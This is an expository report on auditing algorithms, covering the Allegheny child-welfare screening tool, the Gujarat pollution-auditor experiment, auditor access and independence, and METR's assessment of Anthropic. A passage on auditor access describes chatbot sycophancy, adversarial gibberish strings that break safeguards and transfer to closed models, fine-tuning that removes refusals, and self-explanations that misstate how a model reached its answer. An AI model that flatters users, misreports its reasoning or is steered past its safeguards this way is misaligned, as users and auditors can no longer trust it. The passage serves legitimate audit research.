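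The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, written with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a statistical non-profit, describes the county's rules as of 2023. If any score is 18 or higher and the household has a child under 16, staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the tool recommends screening out. In all other cases the screener decides. The county has changed these thresholds several times, and Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gives different ones. It also notes that the investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

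The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But the score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is a decision by officials and a court and only a proxy for harm. Some children suffer harm that nobody notices, and the authorities may remove others without good reason.

### The county's ethical review

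Before launch, the county asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the plan. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they comment on two papers by the tool's developers but report no tests of their own and no interviews with families or screeners.

Dare and Gambrill argued mainly that, because screeners already make mistakes, the ethical question is whether the tool would make fewer. They accepted that it would, and found it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. They were more cautious about race, because Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child-welfare system, and a tool trained on biased decisions could repeat that bias. They compared this with software that sends police to stop young Black men because police stopped such men before. They thought child welfare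 was different, because a high score leads to a home visit that can correct the score and is meant to help the family.

Dare and Gambrill attached conditions to their approval, including staff training, limits on who sees the scores, continued monitoring, and effective help for families. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county's Department of Human Services agreed with most of this, gave staff three hours of training, and hired two evaluators. It decided consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because screeners could already see all the data. Dare and Gambrill had made a similar point but still wanted rules on using information about relatives who were not the main subject of a call.

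NCCPR, a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, objected that Dare had co-written papers with Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development. Anyone can assess the comparative argument regardless of who made it, but the connection matters more for the premise that the tool is more accurate, because the reviewers took that premise from the developers' side.

### Before and after the tool

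After a competition, the county gave Stanford University the contract to evaluate the tool's impact. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) acknowledged that foundations helped fund the tool's development and evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince received records with the names removed. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool was in use, with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018.

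Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within 60 days. The share of these decisions that were accurate rose from 42.9 to 46.6 per cent. After adjusting for changes in the families reported, they estimated that staff correctly screened in about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. They also estimated that staff wrongly screened out 11 more a month, about two-thirds of them Black, but this increase could be due to chance. The improvement partly faded over time, and it faded faster for Black children.

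Dare and Gambrill's ethical review had noted evidence that "field screens", short home visits before the decision to investigate, reduced racial disparities. When the county launched the tool, it stopped requiring these visits for children aged four to six, although staff could still choose to make them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation found that decisions to screen out became less accurate mainly in that age group, and suggested the change in visits as a possible cause. Ecosystem audits are meant to find problems like this, which an audit of the model alone would have missed.

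The county and its evaluators described the racial results differently. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in the tool's effects. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported that the tool had reduced racial disparities in case openings. It explained that investigators had opened more cases on white children, while staff had screened in slightly fewer Black children. The two statements concern different outcomes, so they do not contradict each other, but the summary's headline suggests a stronger result than the evaluators reported.

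In a second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied a revised version of the tool. They compared children reported during the same period before the tool with about 20,000 children reported after October 2019. This time they also examined abuse reports, which staff must investigate regardless of the score. If an outcome changed equally for both kinds of report, the tool was probably not the cause.

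| Change after the revised tool | Reports where the score counts | Abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator opens a case | Down 8 points (20%) | Down 3.8 points (18.4%) |
| Child removed within 180 days | Down 2.7 points (33.4%) | Down 1.5 points (33.3%) |

Removals fell by the same proportion whether or not the score counted, so the evaluators attributed at least part of the fall to other changes in policy and practice. The pandemic also began during the second period, and they could not fully separate its effects.

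The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) makes a stronger claim, listing "100% of gap eliminated" for removals. Before the tool, the removal rate was 8.7 per cent for Black children and 7.3 per cent for white children. Afterwards, the rates were 5.0 and 5.9 per cent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. But the county's table does not mark the reduction in the gap as statistically significant.

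### Workshops with families and staff

Neither evaluation asked families what they thought of the tool. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops on child-welfare algorithms with 83 people, including agency staff, service providers and families who had dealt with child-welfare services. Participants' distrust of the existing system contributed heavily to their discomfort with algorithms. The researchers recommended more transparency and better communication.

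This finding shows a limit of the ethical review. Dare and Gambrill compared the tool with current practice, but someone who thinks the agency already treats families unfairly may not be reassured that software will make its decisions more accurate. The workshops cannot show whether such distrust is justified or how accurate the Allegheny tool is. Two of the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, co-wrote the paper. They had an obvious interest in how to make people more comfortable with algorithms, whereas a group of parents running its own audit might have started by asking whether the agency should use one.

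*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a more detailed exercise, in which people explore a model's data and predictions on screen while an interviewer asks what they consider fair. The results could help determine which fairness measure the statistical studies should use.

### How screeners change the racial gap

Staff often disagree with the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they screened in only 61 per cent of the reports the tool recommended investigating by default, and 31 per cent of those it rated low risk. University researchers have used county records to examine whether this discretion helps.

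De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), used a technical fault that had made the tool show some wrong scores to study how staff responded. Staff's decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool's launch, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could still see the allegations and the family's records, which may have helped them notice that something was wrong.

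In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners. They calculated that following the tool strictly would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The actual gap was 9 points. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information unavailable to the tool.

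The county then told the researchers that it used a different dataset and cleaning steps, partly because one identification number could cover more than one child. The researchers reran the work using the county's approach in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), and the main finding held. These differences therefore do not explain why later researchers viewed the tool more favourably.

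That view comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They used discretionary reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare how screen-in rates for Black and white children changed after the tool was introduced. The tool reduced the gap from 11 percentage points by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. The county's summary of the second evaluation had cited an earlier version of this study for a reduction of 73 per cent.

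In a 2024 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed that the county had hired two of them to build the tool and still worked with them, but had not commissioned the analysis. They dismissed the comparison by Cheng and colleagues as "purely theoretical" because the tool was not designed to work without people.

Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. In an invented county, staff receive reports on 100 Black children, 40 of whom have high scores, and 100 white children, 20 of whom have high scores. Staff screen in 40 per cent of the lower-scoring children with or without the tool. Without the tool, they screen in 60 per cent of the high-scoring Black children and 40 per cent of the high-scoring white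 children. With the tool, they screen in 70 per cent of the high-scoring children in both groups.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Staff with the tool | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Staff who must investigate every high score | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| The tool alone, investigating only high scores | 40 | 20 | 20 |

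The tool narrows the gap here because it draws attention to white children whom staff had overlooked. If the county made the score binding, the gap would grow again. So the objection from Rittenhouse and colleagues fairly describes what the tool has done, but the comparison they dismiss can help anyone decide how much discretion to leave to staff. The example also shows that a narrower gap can come with more investigations of Black families, and in the second Stanford evaluation, screen-in rates rose for both groups.

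### The values in the design

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group had far more access than most outsiders. On request, the county gave them records from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of data from the tool in use in 2021. The records were very similar but not identical to those the developers had used for the second version. The analysts changed individual design choices and calculated what would have happened to families, without trying to decide whether the tool was fair.

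The clearest example is the decision to show one score for the whole household. The ACLU analysis describes an imaginary family in which someone reports concern about a five-year-old with a score of 5. A ten-year-old sibling scores 10 and a fifteen-year-old scores 18, so the county's rules put the whole family in the high-risk group. Taking the highest score also affects larger families more. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of the children in the test data. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that a household with three children had at least one such score would be:

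1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

Siblings share much of their family history, so the real figure would be lower, but a household with three children would still be more likely to have a high score than a household with one. The analysts found that the household rule classified 33 per cent of Black households as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

The county has a reasonable case for looking beyond the child named in the report, since its staff had to assess every child even before the tool existed. But the tool could show each child's score separately instead of a single number, so the screener would know which child had caused the alert.

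The analysts also criticised the use of facts that a family can never change, and of jail and behavioural health records, which reflect whom the authorities have dealt with in the past. Fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed from their homes, though someone who reads "20 out of 20" might expect more. The analysts asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published.

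In Chile, an external audit found that a child-risk system relied on variables associated with poverty instead of safety. The government rejected the results, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon such systems.

### Where the audits agree and clash

| Study | Who arranged it | Evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare and Gambrill | The county | The developers' papers | The planned tool and existing practice |
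| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, both evaluations | The county | County records | Decisions before and after the tool |
| Brown and colleagues | Researchers, including two of the tool's developers | Workshops with 83 people | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | University researchers | County records and interviews | Staff with the tool and the tool alone |
| ACLU | Two non-profits | Training data and model weights | The actual design and alternatives |
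| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Two of the tool's developers and another economist | County records | Racial gaps before and after the tool |

Cheng and colleagues and the ACLU analysts both found that the tool's recommendations alone would single out Black families for investigation more often than others. The county's figures and the university studies show that staff do not simply follow them. None of the statistical studies shows that the tool made the racial gap in investigations worse than it was when staff decided alone.

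Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies count as a good outcome. Most of the Allegheny research judges decisions by whether the agency or its informants report a family again, open a case or remove a child. Those people may share the biases under study. The county itself warned that if people report Black families too readily, a correct decision to screen out a Black child can look like a mistake. Because investigators don't see the score, the case-opening measure is more independent of the tool, but no more independent of the agency.

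A trial in Colorado used a better measure, the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries, which does not depend on the agency's opinion of a family. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see the scores from a similar tool. Access to the scores reduced that number, and also reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Random assignment removes most of the doubts about policy changes and the pandemic that affect the Stanford evaluations. But only 4 per cent of the children in the Colorado system were Black, compared with more than half of those reported in Allegheny County, so the racial result may not hold there.

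People disagree about whether an investigation helps a family, and better data would not settle the matter. Dare and Gambrill's defence of the tool depends on the assumption that it usually does. Members of the ACLU team later argued the opposite in Logic(s)'s *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*, noting that families describe investigations as frightening and stigmatising, and that most end without a finding of maltreatment. Staff who find more neglected white children have improved the system on the first view, but on the second they have extended a harmful practice to more families, even if the racial gap narrows. An auditor could make this dispute easier to resolve by following families after an investigation and recording both the help they received and the harm they experienced.

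### Child-welfare tools in 2025 and 2026

Allegheny County's website still describes the tool as in use, and the county has advised other places considering a similar tool. By 2021, agencies in at least 11 American states were using predictive tools in child welfare, according to research that the ACLU cites.

Recent work suggests that such tools may change less than either side expects. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision and dismissed the score, saying that the algorithm relied too much on past records and did not account for context. The study found no principled resistance to the tools. These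 findings are consistent with those from Allegheny, where screeners followed 61 per cent of default recommendations, and give a reason to expect modest effects even from an accurate model.

Agencies are also trying algorithms at other stages. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (December 2026) reported that Indiana had begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to match foster children with families. Advocates have raised concerns about bias and privacy. Before the algorithm starts, auditors could record how long placements last and how children fare, which would give them a baseline independent of the algorithm's scores.

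## How payment, access and legal risk shape an audit

Ties to the county or the tool's developers may have affected some of the findings in the Allegheny studies, but readers can't measure the effect because the studies addressed different questions. In another field, economists have measured how much an auditor's pay and supervision affect the results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year to measure what they release into air and water. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false readings. But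 plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
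3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

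Towards the end of the study, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent there.

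The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

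The experiment tested all four changes together, and Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. Raji and colleagues nonetheless cite it as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the company they audit does not pay them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that change probably mattered by itself. A central fund without back-checks might achieve much less, because a plant could still pay the auditor privately for a good report.

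### Would the scheme work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the conflict of interest also exists in AI auditing. Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more business.

The remedy would work best for audits that a second firm can repeat. New York City could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on employers, and have another firm recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. If the rules on missing data were clear, a mismatch would suggest that the first auditor was careless or lenient. Repeating an audit of a promise to be "fair" would reveal much less, because two honest auditors could disagree about what is fair.

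Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms. If only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, a developer has less to fear from random assignment. Gujarat's plants also had reason to care whether a report was accurate, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of those that filed audits. By contrast, New York's hiring law sets no pass mark, so a more accurate ratio might only embarrass the employer.

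### Five features of an audit system

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, in areas from organic food to clinical trials, and identified five features that a designer has to decide on. The table includes some of the research they cite on each.

| Feature | What the designer decides | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Whom to audit, and on what question | Complaints about nursing homes predicted how they did at later inspections, but people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets |
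| Independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and for how long | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with places they had inspected before |
| Privileges | What the auditor may see, and what protection the auditor has against retaliation | Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner premises during inspection periods |
| Professional standards | Who may audit, with what training and by what method | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and training with peer review made them more consistent |
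| Action afterwards | Who must publish the result or act on it | Compulsory disclosure of food inspections improved compliance in one study, but other disclosure schemes had little effect |

Wherever companies chose and paid their own third-party auditors, an official body accredited those auditors. Much AI auditing has adopted this payment arrangement without the accreditation. Raji and colleagues warn that such an audit may be no different in practice from an internal audit if the company also sets the scope and access, and little happens afterwards.

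For some features, the evidence does not favour the strictest option. Requiring auditors to rotate between clients makes them less likely to grow too close to one, but an auditor may need months to understand a large platform's data. Very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that the features may interact; for example, access may be useful only to an independent auditor.

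### What black-box access leaves open

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the limits of testing from outside. An auditor with black-box access could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers. Even if the answers matched, the chatbot might still be sycophantic on questions the auditor did not ask.

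An auditor with white-box access could record the model's internal activity during such conversations and train a small program to predict the user's politics from it. If the program does no better than chance, the model may not be detecting the user's politics, in which case it can't act on them. That result is stronger evidence, though the program might also have failed because it was too simple.

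Internal access also helps auditors find rare failures. They can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. For language models, the result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers have developed such strings on openly available models and found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals they couldn't see.

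An auditor who can retrain a model can find abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. A model that refuses to help with a crime may start helping after further training on a small number of examples. The auditor learns what someone could do with the model if they stole it, or if the developer let them retrain it as a customer.

It is even harder for outsiders to find out why a system made a decision. A language model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached the answer. Training data and development records can help auditors trace the cause, for example by revealing that an unrepresentative group of people labelled the data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether managers knew about a fault and what they did about it.

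Some of the researchers who make this case work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. But their argument does not imply that every audit needs every kind of access. Shipt's workers didn't need to see any code to show who had lost pay, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger kinds. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

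### The price of inside access

Pymetrics, a hiring company, opened its source code to auditors from Northeastern University and paid them in advance, which gave them one less reason to please it. But this "cooperative audit", as they called it, let Pymetrics help frame the questions, and the contract limited how much of the results the auditors could share, according to Raji and colleagues.

A company's influence over what an audit asks may matter more than its payment to the auditor. An auditor can answer a narrow question honestly and still miss the main problem. Readers can give weight to the Northeastern team's findings on what it tested, but an independent auditor might have chosen different tests.

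METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had more access to Anthropic than almost any other outside assessor is publicly known to have had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

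In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to a notice at the top of the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said this was because the material could help other developers move faster.

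METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have favoured a different one.

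METR criticized Anthropic's work despite this access. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

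Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial condition more easily than most evaluators because it announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, and no law required the company to grant it access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it.

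The terms also vary between projects. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version. Edits are harder for readers to allow for than redactions, because rewording leaves no visible mark. METR once stated, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

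### Auditors without permission

Auditors who don't ask permission can choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they risk legal trouble. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University, that Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

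The New York researchers ran the Ad Observatory, a public collection of political advertisements. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook sent the letter in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. The company cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

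AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, used a similar extension with about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram favoured. It ended the project in July 2021 after a meeting with Facebook, which owns Instagram. Facebook denied threatening to sue. No court ruled on whether the project was lawful. The case shows that a company may not need a ruling to stop an audit, because a small organisation can rarely afford to go to court.

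Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to seek data on the risks that the largest platforms and search engines pose to society. Universities and non-profit groups can ask for access to data that is already public on the platform. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for internal data. Applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

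In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The duty to provide that access has therefore been enforced, but it applies only to the largest services. It would not have helped Eticas obtain RisCanvi's records from Catalonia's prisons, and it would not help a job applicant examine a hiring tool.

In the United States, the main legal worry for auditors has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that might have made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Auditors often break these terms when they collect data automatically or open accounts under fake names. Raji and colleagues note that the researcher Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin joined the ACLU in campaigning against this use of the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that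 people who are entitled to information on a computer do not violate the act merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

The ruling reduced the risk of prosecution, but a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the Department of Justice also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so someone testing for racial bias can't be sure it applies. A later administration could also withdraw it.

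### The case for keeping auditors out

Companies have some good reasons to limit auditors' access. Training data and user records contain personal information. Someone who stole a powerful model could use it without the developer's safeguards. A developer that expects an audit to leak its trade secrets also has less reason to invest in developing them. Attackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

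Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have handled similar risks, and they describe three kinds of safeguard. An auditor can test the model through a controlled connection, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real ones. This is difficult because some outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Where a test needs fuller access, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can also set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

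Casper and colleagues also point out that rival companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. An employee who changes jobs may therefore be more likely to pass on trade secrets than an auditor is.

These safeguards protect the material while an auditor examines it, but they don't determine what the public may learn afterwards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. This is a strong objection to heavy redaction. When accountants withhold a client's ledgers, readers still know what rules the accountants applied. METR had to decide for itself how to weigh the evidence about Anthropic, so other researchers would learn more from seeing that evidence than from reading the conclusion.

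A fair compromise would be to take the final decision about redactions away from the company. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone adjudicate when a developer objects to an auditor's request for access. The same person could decide whether a passage contains a trade secret or would only embarrass the company.

### Overseeing the auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned fees for both financial audits and consulting from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After the scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that the board's inspections improved audits, partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

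They propose a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate body. It could set standards, vet auditors for access to confidential systems, require them to rotate, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor or pay them from a central fund, as in Gujarat. Auditors would file their reports in a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. A national system for reporting incidents would help the board decide where to send auditors, though its staff would have to seek out people who seldom complain.

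Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers have found little consistent evidence that stricter licensing improves the work, but it tends to reduce the number of practitioners. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, with limited legal immunity for auditors who follow the rules. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor would lose their credentials.

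The proposal has costs. American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules Congress passed after Enron, according to one study Raji and colleagues cite. A small developer could not afford that, so a levy would have to depend on a company's size.

Accreditation could also harm the independent auditors it is meant to help. Neither Shipt's workers nor the Twitter users who tested the cropping software had credentials. If courts and regulators came to treat only accredited audits as legitimate, companies could more easily dismiss findings from uncredentialed auditors. The board could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for auditors who want access to confidential material and leaving everyone else free to test what they can see.

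## Surveys of auditors and studies of what audits change

Many of the people who would need accreditation give it low priority. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked 152 people in and around the field to rank 13 possible regulations, and 75 put the accreditation of auditors last. The respondents' top priority was a law requiring audits, followed by a duty to tell people when software makes decisions about them. The researchers still recommend considering accreditation, because many auditors worried that their colleagues' work was not rigorous.

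### What auditors value and what they document

Costanza-Chock and colleagues first listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to all 189 organisations. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit.

Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about affected people, 19 (41 per cent) considered it critical to involve those most at risk of harm. Only two supplied a link to documents showing that they had done so. Of all respondents, 82 per cent wanted the law to require auditors to disclose results, and they split almost evenly between full results and key figures. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their own work, seven supplied some documentation and only four supplied results.

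Several respondents said that client agreements prevented them from sharing anything, so the missing links do not prove that the other 17 auditors ignored affected people. The interviews still give some reason for doubt. The head of internal audit at a social media company, who had attended many workshops with sticky notes, told the researchers, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

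The survey also provides little information about auditors who work mainly with communities, because the researchers did not systematically seek them out. Most respondents were American, and one each came from Africa, Asia and South America. The answers predate New York's hiring audits and the European Union's platform audits, so practice may have changed since.

Auditors often could not get auditees to act on their findings. In the survey, 65 per cent said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The second figure may overstate the problem, because it counts any auditor who has ever had even one recommendation rejected, and some recommendations may have deserved rejection. Respondents of all kinds thought outside pressure mattered, and 89 per cent agreed that companies act on ethical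 problems only when the public pushes them.

Auditors named cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees blamed this unwillingness on legal advice. A company that measures discrimination in its own software creates evidence that someone could use against it in court, so its lawyers may advise against measuring it.

### Many tools for measuring, few for acting

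For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and sorted 390 audit tools by the audit stage they support. They counted software, checklists, databases and guidebooks as tools.

| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Analysing performance | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculates fairness measures |
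| Discovering harms | 43 | The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, which relies on data donation |
| Advocacy | 13 | The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
| Access that the auditee provides | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets |

The paper's own table gives slightly higher counts for most stages, but the order is the same. The largest group includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents but only six tools that help affected people take part in setting a standard.

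These counts are a rough guide to what auditors lack. One good database of incidents might serve everyone, and adding to the 75 statements of principles already counted probably wouldn't help anyone. A tenants' group trying to stop its landlord from using a screening program may need a lawyer more than software. The search was conducted in English and found mostly Western tools, so it will have missed some.

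The interviews are better evidence of what auditors need. Auditors said getting data they could trust was among their hardest problems. For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access. Auditors who used such access often had to explain in advance what they planned to test, which could compromise the result. Several interviewees wanted the law to make companies disclose which AI systems they run, since an outsider cannot audit a system without knowing it exists.

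### Bans, lawsuits and redesigns

Academic auditors also concentrate on measurement. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 papers published between 2018 and 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and classified only 15 as ecosystem audits. They then checked which abstracts mentioned accountability.

| Type of paper | Abstracts | Abstracts that mention accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem audits | 15 | 5 (33%) |
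| Commentary on auditing | 64 | 18 (28%) |
| Product and model audits | 212 | 29 (14%) |
| Data audits | 46 | 4 (9%) |

Ecosystem auditors seem the most likely to say they want to hold someone to account, but the comparison rests on five papers. If two of those abstracts had used a different word, the share would have been 20 per cent. Auditors can also hold a company to account without using the term.

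Birhane and colleagues looked at universities and six other domains to find out what audits had achieved. They searched audit reports and news coverage for changes such as new policies, fines and altered algorithms.

| Domain | What followed some of the audits |
|---|---|
| Journalism | The US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements |
| Civil society | The ACLU won a court order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities |
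| Law firms | The British Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications, after a challenge by Foxglove |
| Government | Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Companies' published audits | Google used some of the findings in designing its celebrity recognition product |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear, though ORCAA had some indirect influence on a White House policy document |
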